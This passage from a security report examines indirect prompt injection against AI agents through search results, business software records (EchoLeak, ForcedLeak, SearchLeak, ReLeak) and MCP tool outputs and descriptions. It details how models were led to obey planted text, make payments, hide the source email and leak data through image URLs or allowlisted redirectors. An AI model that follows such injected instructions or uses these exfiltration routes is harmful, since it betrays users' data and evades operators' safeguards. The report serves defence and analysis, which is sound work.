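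The planted text was a recommendation, and a model may treat an instruction to send an email quite differently. The retrieval rates should still apply to an instruction planted in the same place, because the page ranks for its original content. Excluding all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. It would hurt a support agent's answers even more, since the solution to an obscure error is often on a forum.

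### Choosing a query with little competition

An attacker with a website can look for or create a query that hardly anyone else has tried to answer. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns from 2026 that combined search manipulation with hidden instructions.

In one attack, the attacker set up documentation for a fake software library and filled the page with keywords about installing it and fixing errors. The page came first in searches for the library's name, which was not hard because the attacker had invented the name. Ten repositories that the attacker ran on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also linked to this and similar sites. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 payment as a routine step to get a licence key. The attacker put the same claim in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts that site owners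 supply for search engines.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar address. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the main source for searches such as "DeBank Login". This attacker did have to compete with the real DeBank, and none of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the official site. GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it was shown with other sources but without the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the fake alone.

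Zscaler gave no figure for how often a search would lead an agent to either site, so its results cover only what happens after an agent gets there. The DeBank test suggests that ranking matters even after the planted page has entered the context, because the other search results can give a model grounds to reject the page.

### A case that went all the way through: ChatGPT in 2025

Tenable's researchers got a page through every step in ChatGPT, a live commercial product. They made websites about niche subjects with distinctive names, including a humorous one about their own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it found and cited their site.

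Bing would have been less likely to index a page that contained only an injected instruction. Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, describes how researchers set up their server to send the instruction to OpenAI's crawler, which identified itself in its request headers, and a harmless page to everyone else, including Bing. The planted text then changed the answer given to a user who asked about the LLM Ninjas, even though the user had not clicked a link or named a website.

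Serving different pages to different visitors also makes an attack harder to investigate, because an operator who looks into a strange answer will probably open the cited page in a browser and see the harmless version. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that sites can still recognise the page-fetchers of research agents. A record is useful as evidence only if it contains the text that the agent's fetcher received.

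OpenAI had separated the model that read web pages from the one that talked to the user. SearchGPT did the browsing and had no access to the user's stored memories or earlier conversation, so an attacker who took it over could not steal them directly. But SearchGPT's output went into the conversation, where ChatGPT read it on the next turn. Tenable planted an instruction that made SearchGPT end its summary with a second instruction for ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed it, apparently treating the text as its own earlier output. A display bug let the researchers hide this second instruction from the user.

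SearchGPT delivered the summary, but the outsider had effectively written part of it, and nothing in the conversation recorded that. A second model can reduce what an injected instruction can reach, but if it returns free text to the main model, it can also pass the instruction on.

The remaining barrier was url_safe, a service OpenAI used to check addresses before ChatGPT showed them. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to display a link or image whose address would carry data to their server. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that the check always approved addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results link to each website through a bing.com address that redirects to it, so every site in Bing's index, including Tenable's, had an address that passed the check. These redirect addresses are fixed and can't carry new text, but the researchers could still spell out private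 information by having ChatGPT load a different one for each letter.

OpenAI's check thus relied on the reputation of an address that Microsoft gave to any site it had indexed. Indexing a page does not mean that Microsoft has judged it safe.

Tenable reported these flaws from December 2024 onwards. BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in ChatGPT that enable zero click data theft* reports that OpenAI improved url_safe and added protection against links that open ChatGPT and submit a prompt automatically, another flaw Tenable found. OpenAI needed more than one attempt to fix the problem with those links. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) shows that OpenAI had released a fix to all users by the end of April 2025, but Tenable found the flaw still there on May 6. The March 2025 advisory on search results listed no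 fix. In November 2025 Tenable said several of its demonstrations still worked on GPT-5, and showed the LLM Ninjas attack succeeding there.

### Pages that mislead without giving orders

A planted page can also change what an agent does by giving it false facts. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested this on two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers took 641 hard research questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and had a model write an authoritative-sounding document supporting it.

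When the researchers put the document straight into the search results, the agents gave the wrong answer about 80 percent of the time. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence. They then placed the documents in a collection with more than 100,000 clean ones and let the agents find them using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9 percent of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 percent. With less specific documents, each supporting a single fact from the question, the attack succeeded 18.5 percent of the time.

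The drop from 80 to 23 percent shows how much a test that skips retrieval overstates the danger. Even the 23 percent comes from a test that favoured the attacker, who wrote each document knowing the exact question. But the researchers counted only exact matches with the planted answer, so they may have missed some successes.

Chen, Ren and colleagues directly compared false evidence with hidden instructions. They replaced up to three of the top search results with planted pages and asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Hidden instructions to recommend the attacker's product succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases on average. Three fake pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8 percent, and fake pages that cited one another succeeded in 37.2 percent. Across all cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while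 Gemini 3 Flash did so 31.4 percent of the time.

Warning the agent may not help much. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents and found that a defensive prompt made them check sources more often but rarely helped them recover from the false evidence.

This means an outsider may not need to give the support firm's agent any instructions. A forum comment with a false support address for the software could lead the agent to send customers there, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none.

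### Filtering pages before the model reads them

A search service could remove suspicious pages after ranking them and before passing them on. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built and tested such a filter. It gives each page a score from 0 to 1:

$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)$$

Here $r$ is the page's relevance to the query, $a$ measures signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords, and $i$ is the likelihood that the page contains an instruction. The products $ar$ and $ir$ let those two signals count differently on highly relevant pages. The researchers fitted the weights to examples, and $\sigma$ is a standard function that converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The filter works down the top 100 results, skips any page that scores above about 0.974, and stops once it has kept ten pages.

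The researchers tested 300 queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and made four kinds of planted page for each query. With BM25 ranking, the share of planted pages that reached the top ten fell as follows.

| Planted page | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Title stuffed with query words | 100% | 8.3% |
| Doorway page that opens with a summary matching the query | 100% | 23.0% |
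| Copy of a relevant abstract with an instruction added | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Query words hidden in the page's metadata | 100% | 12.3% |
| All four | 94.1% | 15.8% |

The filter barely affected the ranking of legitimate results. A standard measure of ranking quality, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.660 to 0.658. The filter also worked about equally well with two other ranking methods.

These numbers come from an easy setting. All three ranking methods are lightweight, and none uses the modern embedding models that Chang and colleagues attacked. The filter was developed using all four kinds of page, though not the same queries or instructions. No attacker tried to get around it, and someone who knew how it worked could write a less conspicuous page. Instructions phrased as ordinary questions were already hard to catch: with one of the other ranking methods, half of the pages containing a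 question about the sentiment of a text still got through.

The study shows that the filter reduces the exposure rate, but not that it prevents harm. In a follow-up with two small models and 104 planted pages, Zhou and colleagues confirmed no case in which a model carried out the instruction, even with the filter off.

False alarms would matter more on the open web than in this test. The filter wrongly removed about 0.6 percent of clean results. If planted instructions were as rare in search results as Khodayari and colleagues found them to be on web pages, the filter would hide more than 700 harmless pages for every planted one. That may be tolerable, since another page usually takes the missing one's place, but a page's removal would be poor grounds for accusing its site of an attack.

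Most operators couldn't run this filter themselves, because it needs the ranking scores and the top 100 candidates. The commercial search service that Chen, Ren and colleagues used returned at most ten results per call. If the text is readable rather than encrypted, an operator could score those ten results and drop the worst, but it would have no others to replace them with.

### What search providers filter and disclose

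Some providers now advertise protection. Geekflare's *8 Best Web Search APIs for AI Agents and LLMs (2026 Guide)* says Tavily passes every request through security layers that block any attempt at prompt injection. That is a much stronger claim than Zhou and colleagues make for their own filter, and the guide gives no detection rate to support it. An operator comparing providers would want to know what share of planted pages a filter stops and what share of clean pages it wrongly blocks, ideally from tests against an attacker who has studied the filter.

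Other providers leave the job to the customer. Pridgen (2026), head of security at the search company You.com, warns in *When the Web Page Fights Back* that planted instructions can redirect an agent's next search or its tool calls, and tells teams building research agents to audit their own retrieval. Nimble (2026), which also sells web search, says search results enter the context with no layer separating them from the user's words.

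Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool also filter results, but for a different purpose. The model writes a short program that sorts through the results, and only what the program keeps enters the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* presents this as a way to get better answers from less text. The program might remove an instruction unrelated to the query. The outsider's forum comment would be harder to remove, because the instruction shares a paragraph with a plausible answer to the customer's question.

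The same tool lets operators restrict searches to chosen domains or exclude some. This limits who can supply text, but it doesn't check what any page contains. By default, Anthropic includes the search queries and result entries in its response. For agents that don't need the raw search content, the operator can have those entries left out once a filtering program has finished with the results. The model's answer stays the same, but the operator loses its list of the pages that the search returned, which it would need to trace an injected instruction to its source.

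## How does hosted business software carry an outsider's text to an internal agent?

If a firm's agent works through every support ticket, it will read whatever an outsider writes in one. The ticket doesn't have to rank in a search first, as a forum comment does.

Most business software accepts text from outsiders. Anyone can send an employee an email, and calendar invitations usually arrive the same way. A web enquiry form turns a stranger's message into a sales record. A business partner with editing rights can add a paragraph to a shared document. The text is then kept in a store that the firm treats as internal because only employees can read most of its contents.

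### Who can read a record, and who wrote it

Suppose the accounting-software firm also gives its support staff an assistant that searches the ticket system. An employee asks it to summarise the day's billing complaints. The assistant uses the employee's permissions, so it can read every customer's tickets. One complaint, sent by the outsider, contains an instruction to collect other customers' contact details and send them to an outside address.

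The ticket system lets the employee open the outsider's ticket because answering tickets is her job. When the assistant follows the instruction in the ticket and looks up the other customers, the system allows that too, because she may open their records. The system applies the employee's permissions correctly both times, but it never checks whether the outsider has the authority to ask for those records.

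Microsoft's business assistant, Copilot, works on the same principle. Microsoft says it accesses only data that the user already has permission to view, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. This stops one employee from using the assistant to read another's private files if the permissions are right, but outdated sharing settings and overly broad groups often give people more access than anyone intended. Fixing these would reduce what an injected instruction could collect, but the outsider's ticket would still reach the employee who has to answer it.

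The firm would need to list who can write to each field, as well as who can read it, to find where an outsider's text could reach the agent. Anyone with a web browser can fill in the customer's message. Only employees can add an internal note, but they may paste a customer's email into one.

### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, files and chat history for material relevant to a question and gives what it finds to a language model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security stole data from Copilot by sending one email.

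The email could come from any address. Microsoft had a classifier to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, but the researchers got past it by writing the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. The instructions reached Copilot only when the employee asked it a question that caused it to retrieve the email. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

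Copilot would normally retrieve an email about one subject only for questions on that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many things employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instruction in each section. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it's unclear how often this would have worked in a mailbox full of genuine messages on the same topics.

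Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model followed the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image. A browser automatically loads an image by sending a request to its address, so the request would carry the information out.

Microsoft had two protections against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. One domain on the list belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server.

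Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the patch on its own systems. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft told them that it had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later academic case study, also records no attacks on real users. The flaw's severity scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

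### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry to Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature adds enquiries from a public web form to those records. *ForcedLeak* (Noma Labs, 2025) used that form as the entry point for injected instructions.

Most fields on the form held 40 or 80 characters, too few for a complicated instruction, but the description field held 42,000. Salesforce stored the researchers' enquiry as a lead, its term for a potential customer. The instruction had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead, which in a real company could be weeks later.

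In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The planted text was a list of questions and requests, one of which asked for the email addresses of other leads. The employee's request made the attack easier because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead asked. Noma describes the request's wording as optimised, and the attack might have worked less well with a plainer request, such as one for a summary of the enquiry. Still, employees do ask for replies to enquiries, and a person doing the job would know not to give a stranger other leads' email addresses.

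Agentforce looked up the addresses and put them in an image's URL, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce also limited which domains could supply images, but one domain on its list had expired. Noma bought it for $5 and received the data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and released patches that stop agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a Salesforce alert that describes the list as protection after a prompt injection has succeeded. The patches did not remove planted leads from the database, so an agent could still read them. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions. Noma's attack was a demonstration, and its report names no real victims.

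### SearchLeak: a link instead of a record

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time through a link rather than anything planted in the company's records. The link led to Microsoft's own website and had an instruction in the part of the address that normally holds the user's search terms. The attacker could send it by email or any chat service. When an employee clicked it, Copilot's search page opened and carried out the instruction as if the employee had typed it. Tenable had found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's links the year before.

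A planted email can stay in the store for months and take effect whenever an employee's question causes it to be retrieved. A crafted link works as soon as the employee clicks it and leaves nothing in the store to clean up. The two attacks also need different defences. EchoLeak's instruction reached the model among retrieved documents, which a cautious system could give little authority. SearchLeak's instruction arrived as the user's own request, so the same system would have given it the employee's full authority.

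In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote the title of an email into an image address. Some services put login codes in email titles. Microsoft had a safeguard that converted Copilot's finished answer into harmless text, but the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains and had an image-search feature that would fetch a picture from any address. Bing's servers then passed the title to the attacker's server.

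Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry for the flaw (CVE-2026-42824), appeared on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published. It lists the flaw as critical, not exploited and fully mitigated by Microsoft, with no action required from customers. SearchLeak was therefore another demonstration by researchers, with no known victims.

### The second half of 2026

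On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from the group that had found EchoLeak and is now part of the security company Cato Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that all three begin with an outsider's email, which Copilot reads while handling an ordinary request. They differ in how the data gets out.

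- Copilot puts the data in an image address, and Bing fetches it.
- Copilot creates a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems open the address when they process the file.
- Copilot runs a program that sends the data directly, from an isolated environment that was supposed to have no outside connection.

Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes the same research and reports no real attacks, although its headline uses the word "campaign".

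HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports another attack from this period, in which the security company Rubrik hid instructions in a file. Once a user uploaded the file to Copilot, the instructions let an attacker question the user's Copilot while the user saw only a harmless answer. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in April.

The developer Willison (2025) describes a system as vulnerable to such attacks when it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The first two are hard to remove from an office assistant, because its job is to answer questions about private records and much of a company's correspondence comes from outside. This helps explain why fixes for these flaws have concentrated on how data leaves the system. But large software suites have many services that will fetch a web address, and the request can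 carry data out. SearchLeak used Bing this way, and less than two months after Microsoft published its fix, Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws, one of which used Bing again.

Ravia proposed a rule that would apply earlier in the attack, under which text from outside the organisation should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. He calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation". The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but if applied strictly, it would also stop an assistant from using an internal price list to answer a customer's email. A workable version would have to distinguish the customer's reasonable request from an attacker's, which again raises the question of authority.

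Cato, which sells security products for AI, concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak, but there is some evidence of improvement. According to Cato's report, as TechRadar quotes it, Copilot refused a direct instruction and complied only when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement. The researchers also used AI agents to generate and test their prompts, which suggests the attack is harder to write by hand, but an attacker can use AI agents too.

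### What the customer could see

An EchoLeak victim who noticed a strange answer might still have had trouble finding the cause. Copilot normally cites the messages it uses, but Ravia's team got it to omit the malicious email by adding an instruction not to mention it. The path of each attack indicates where it would have left other traces.

| Attack | Trace in the customer's own records | Traffic from the employee's browser | Visible only on the vendor's side |
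|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The email | Request to a Teams address with the stolen data in it | What the model read; the request from Teams to the attacker |
| ForcedLeak | The lead | Request to a domain with Salesforce's name in it | What the model read |
| SearchLeak | The message containing the link, if it came through a company system | The link, then a request to Bing with the stolen data in it | What the model read; the request from Bing to the attacker |
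| ReLeak, through a document | The email and the new file | Nothing that carries the data out | The background request to the attacker |
| ReLeak, through a program | The email | Nothing that carries the data out | The program's request to the attacker |

The third column may list more than a customer can see, because browsers encrypt these requests. A company would see the full addresses only if it decrypts its employees' web traffic or records activity inside the browser. Even then, requests to Teams and Bing would look ordinary in an office that uses Microsoft's software. SearchLeak was the easiest to spot, because the instruction was in the link. Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search addresses that contain code or instructions to put data in an image address.

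Monitoring the employee's computer doesn't help when the vendor's servers send the data. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's background systems could transmit the data even after the conversation with Copilot had ended. The same problem arose with ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's research agent that began with an email to a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent made the request from the provider's side, so the theft might not appear in the user's browser or the company's device monitoring. The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

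This also affects how much weight to give statements that nobody exploited a flaw. The vendor has the best evidence, and customers mostly can't check it. A researcher who knows of no victims may have had no way to find any.

### Audit logs and author fields

Vendors supply some records of how their AI features are used. Microsoft's audit service, Purview, logs each exchange with Copilot for the customer. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, each entry identifies the user, lists the files and messages Copilot accessed, and can flag an item in which Microsoft detected an injected instruction. It omits the text of the question and answer, which an investigator has to retrieve separately. Salesforce can store the prompts and answers from its AI features, but the customer has to switch this on.

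A flag for detected injections is least useful for an attack like EchoLeak, because the email got past the detector. The investigator would have a list of messages Copilot had read and would need to work out which one was hostile. A list is still much better than none, especially if it shows which messages came from outside the company.

Author fields can name someone who didn't write the text. An email has one sender's address for the whole message, including any text copied or forwarded from someone else. A shared document may record who made each edit, but an employee who pastes in a paragraph from a supplier becomes its recorded author. With Salesforce's web form, the administrator chooses an employee account to appear as the creator of incoming leads, so a planted lead would name an employee who didn't write it. A separate field can show that the lead came from the web if the company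 has set up its form to fill that in.

An operator that runs its own agent can work around this by labelling text by the field it came from. For example, it could mark everything in a lead's description as an outsider's words, whatever the creator field contains. It would have to add the labels before the fields merge into one block of text, which may happen in the vendor's software or in an MCP server that connects the agent to it.

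### When the assistant comes with the software

The firm in the support example writes its agent's instructions, chooses the tools and runs the client. If it instead switches on an assistant built into its ticket software, the ticket company does most of that, and the two companies share the role of operator. The firm still decides who can use the assistant and which records those people can open, but it no longer controls how the assistant assembles its context and may be unable to add its own filter.

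Because Microsoft hosts the software, it could fix EchoLeak and SearchLeak for every customer at once, whereas a small firm with its own agent might never learn that it had a similar flaw. But customers have to wait for the vendor's fix and can't inspect it. Antipov (2026), in *Минус половина бюджета за клик*, reports that Microsoft had not completely fixed one Copilot flaw 144 days after learning of it. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce's customers could do a little more themselves, by applying the trusted-address settings and checking their stored leads.

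A firm using the software can still limit the damage through permissions. It could have one employee account handle new enquiries with the assistant, and give that account no access to existing customers' records. The assistant would still read the outsider's text and might obey it, but it couldn't look up those records. The drawback is that an employee using that account couldn't ask the assistant whether a new enquiry came from an existing customer.

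## How does an MCP server relay or add instructions?

The support agent looks up product manuals on an MCP server that a third party runs. The server can put text into the agent's context when the agent searches a manual, but it also does so as soon as the firm connects it, before any customer has asked a question. The server's owner may have written that text or may be passing on something a stranger wrote.

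### What enters the context at each stage

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of an MCP server into registration, invocation and response. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification released on 28 July 2026 sets out the messages for each stage.

At registration, the firm adds the documentation server to its client, which requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a tool description, which is text explaining what the tool does and when the model should use it. The client normally copies all of this into the model's context.

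At invocation, the model chooses a tool and writes a call, such as one that searches the manual for an error code. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server. This step sends information out of the firm but brings in no new text from the server. The specification advises clients to show the inputs to the user first, in case they contain data that shouldn't leave the firm.

The server responds to a call with a result, which can include text, images, links to documents or whole documents. If the call fails, the server writes an error message, which the client should pass to the model so that the model can correct the call. The server can also respond with a request for more information, such as a username, and it writes the wording of that request.

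| Stage | What the client and server exchange | Server text that enters the context | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A request for the tool list, and the list | Tool names, descriptions and input formats | The server's developer |
| Invocation | The tool's name and the model's inputs | None | Nobody |
| Response | A result, an error or a request for more input | Whatever the reply contains | The developer, or anyone whose text the server retrieved |

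Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a hostile server can manipulate a model even if the model never calls the server's tools. The firm's agent reads the documentation server's tool descriptions even while it handles a refund unrelated to the manual. The exposure rate for text in a tool description is therefore close to 100 percent, whereas the agent could read the forum comment only if it appeared in the search results. The code-writing designs that Felendler and colleagues studied can lower that rate because they load tool definitions only after the user asks a question, and only those that seem relevant to it.

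### An honest server that passes on a stranger's text

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the servers were honest and looked at how often an outsider's text could pass through them. They randomly selected 20 of 86 popular servers and took up to ten tools from each, 177 tools in total. The sample included servers for GitHub, Slack, Notion and Brave Search.

A program called MCPSEC, running on GPT-5.4, read only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. It guessed where each tool's data came from and whether an outsider could plant an instruction there, and it flagged 143 tools. The researchers then read the source code of those tools and ran them.

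Of the 143 tools, 132 (92.3 percent) did nothing to remove or neutralise instructions in the text they returned. Five filtered the text partly, and six filtered it effectively. At run time, 104 (72.7 percent) could carry attacker-controlled text into the context. Sixteen of these returned the text word for word, and 88 rearranged it in ways that could still preserve an instruction.

Both percentages cover only tools that MCPSEC had already flagged as suspicious, so they probably overstate the rates for MCP tools in general. But even if all 34 unflagged tools had perfect filters, about 75 percent of the 177 tools would still have no filters.

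The researchers confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable. To avoid posting a live attack, they put a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as a message or an issue report, and checked that the tool returned it. They then swapped the marker for an injected instruction inside their own copy of the server. A tool counted as vulnerable if it returned the instruction in a usable form, whether or not any model obeyed it. The 95 is therefore the number of tools shown to pass injected instructions into the context, not a measure of how often attacks succeed. The researchers couldn't test some of the other 82 tools without paid access or irreversible side effects, so more than 95 may be vulnerable.

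For one tool, the researchers ran the whole attack. They asked an agent to summarise a web page it had opened through the Chrome DevTools server. The agent followed an instruction on the page and sent the browser's stored login data to an outside server. The researchers used a locally hosted model and fake credentials, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against a commercial agent.

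Some of these routes are easy to overlook. For example, when an agent merges a proposed change on GitHub, the tool's reply can include a title written by an outside contributor, even though merging seems like work between colleagues. In the researchers' comparison, a simpler AI agent that judged each tool as a whole missed 14 of the 95 vulnerable tools, mostly in workplace software of this kind. MCPSEC, which examined individual fields, missed only one. However, it also flagged 143 tools, compared with the simpler agent's 98, and flagging more tools makes it easier to catch the vulnerable ones.

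### The four conditions, applied to the documentation server

Zhang and colleagues judge each route by four conditions, all of which must hold for an attack to work. Suppose the documentation server offers one tool that searches the manual, including notes contributed by users, and another that looks up the software's latest version number.

| Condition | What the attack needs | Manual search | Version lookup |
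|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The outsider's wording survives the trip | Met: the server returns passages word for word | Met: the server returns the number as stored |
| Attacker control | An outsider can write to the source | Met: anyone with an account can add a note | Not met: only the owner's staff can edit it |
| Expressiveness | The output can express an instruction | Met: the output is free text | Not met: the output is a few digits |
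| Sanitisation | Nothing removes the instruction on the way | Probably met, but the firm can't see | Makes no difference here |

The server's owner could stop the attack by changing any one of these, for example by leaving user notes out of the results. The firm can't change the server, but it could allow the version lookup and block the manual search, or filter the results in its own client.

Fidelity is the least reliable defence of the four. The researchers rate a summary as low fidelity because summarising can drop the outsider's words. But Tenable's attack on ChatGPT worked despite a summarising step, because the model writing the summary obeyed the planted text.

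The protection that Zhang and colleagues found was mostly accidental. For 38 of the flagged tools, the source code fully or partly contradicted the attack that MCPSEC predicted. Of these, 24 happened to reduce the outside text to something like an identifier, a count or a status code, and only six had an effective filter. A developer who later made the replies of one of those 24 tools more informative could remove the protection without noticing.

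### Trusting the reply instead of the writer

Few servers filter what they return, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because developers treat a valid API response as safe input for a model. (An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another.) When the documentation server fetches a page, its code can check that the reply came from the right database and has the expected format. A user's note containing an injected instruction passes both checks. Neither check shows who wrote the text, and the danger depends on the writer, so the researchers argue that text from an outside source should not be trusted.

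This diagnosis is an inference from the code. The researchers don't report asking the developers, some of whom may have thought filtering was the client's job. The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. It doesn't define sanitising, and documentation is hard to sanitise because it is full of legitimate instructions, such as deleting a configuration file and restarting the program. A filter that removed everything resembling a command would ruin a manual.

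Zhang and colleagues recommend that servers return as little outside text as the task allows. When a server must return some, they recommend that it record where the text came from and separate it from the server's own words. The specification's optional labels for returned content cover only its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. A server could add an author field to its structured data, but there is no standard one, so each client would have to be programmed to look for it.

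### Context7: a documentation server with a field for instructions

The company Upstash runs Context7, a server in Zhang and colleagues' sample that gives AI coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, developers had downloaded it more than 8 million times. Its Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainer write instructions specifically for AI assistants, and the MCP server passed them on.

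Researchers at the security company Noma found that Context7 did not sanitise these instructions. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, an advisory that credits Noma's Eli Ainhorn, says that an attacker could use the feature to make a connected coding agent send out stored credentials and delete files. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, gives the same description and lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected.

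The outsider in the support example had to disguise an instruction as part of a forum answer, but Context7 had a field meant for instructions, so filtering them out would have removed the feature. A library's maintainer has some authority to give instructions here, for example to tell programmers to use a new function instead of an old one, but that authority doesn't extend to the credentials on a programmer's computer.

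Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck scored it 6.4 out of 10, or medium. In its detailed rating, VulnCheck listed the potential harm as none for Context7 itself and high for other systems. Context7 could have kept working normally while the agents that relied on it leaked data, so its owner might have seen no sign of trouble.

### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

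A hostile developer can put instructions in the tool description, which enters the context even if the agent never searches the manual. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning" and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers and clients vulnerable to it.

*The Model Context Problem* illustrates the attack with a tool that looks like a simple calculator. The tool's description instructs the model to read the user's SSH key and include it among the calculator's inputs. The model then sends the key to the attacker's own server in an ordinary tool call, so the attacker needs no email tool or image link to extract it.

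A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses other servers' tools, because the agent reads all the descriptions in one context. If the documentation server's owner turned hostile, the owner could use a description to instruct the agent to cc an outside address on every email. The agent would do this with the firm's own email tool, so the documentation server would receive no unusual calls.

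These instructions are hard to filter because a tool description is supposed to guide the model. For example, a tool's developer may legitimately instruct the model to use the tool for error codes. But the developer's authority covers only that tool. Developers exceed it if they use the description to mention other tools or private files, or to tell the model to hide something from the user.

The MCPTox benchmark, published in August 2025, measured how often such attacks worked. It tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built around 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. According to *The Model Context Problem*, the attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at a rate of 72.8 percent. More capable models tended to be more susceptible, which the article attributes to their greater ability to follow instructions.

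Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3 percent of cases. In the other cases, it may have obeyed the poisoned description, ignored it, or tried to follow it and failed.

All the models named in that account are now well out of date. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites newer results from a January 2026 paper, with success rates of up to 84.2 percent across 12 agents. That is the paper's highest rate, so it isn't a good estimate for a typical agent, and it also predates the latest models. Still, the benchmark and the paper established that tool descriptions could steer many agents. The bigger change since then is that real attackers have started to use them.

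### A server that changes after approval

An operator could review a server before connecting it, but some servers offer little to review. Zhang and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry, of which 3,007 (16.0 percent) listed a remote address but no public package or link to source code. MCPSEC can examine such a server from its tool descriptions for about $1.65, but this assumes that the descriptions are truthful.

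Public code doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* points out that MCP has no way to verify that a running tool matches the one reviewed at installation. Signatures help somewhat, but a developer can still sign a harmful update.

In September 2025, the security company Koi disclosed what it called the first real malicious MCP server. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, and developers were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. From version 1.0.16 onwards, it copied every email, including password resets, invoices and internal memos, to its creator's server.

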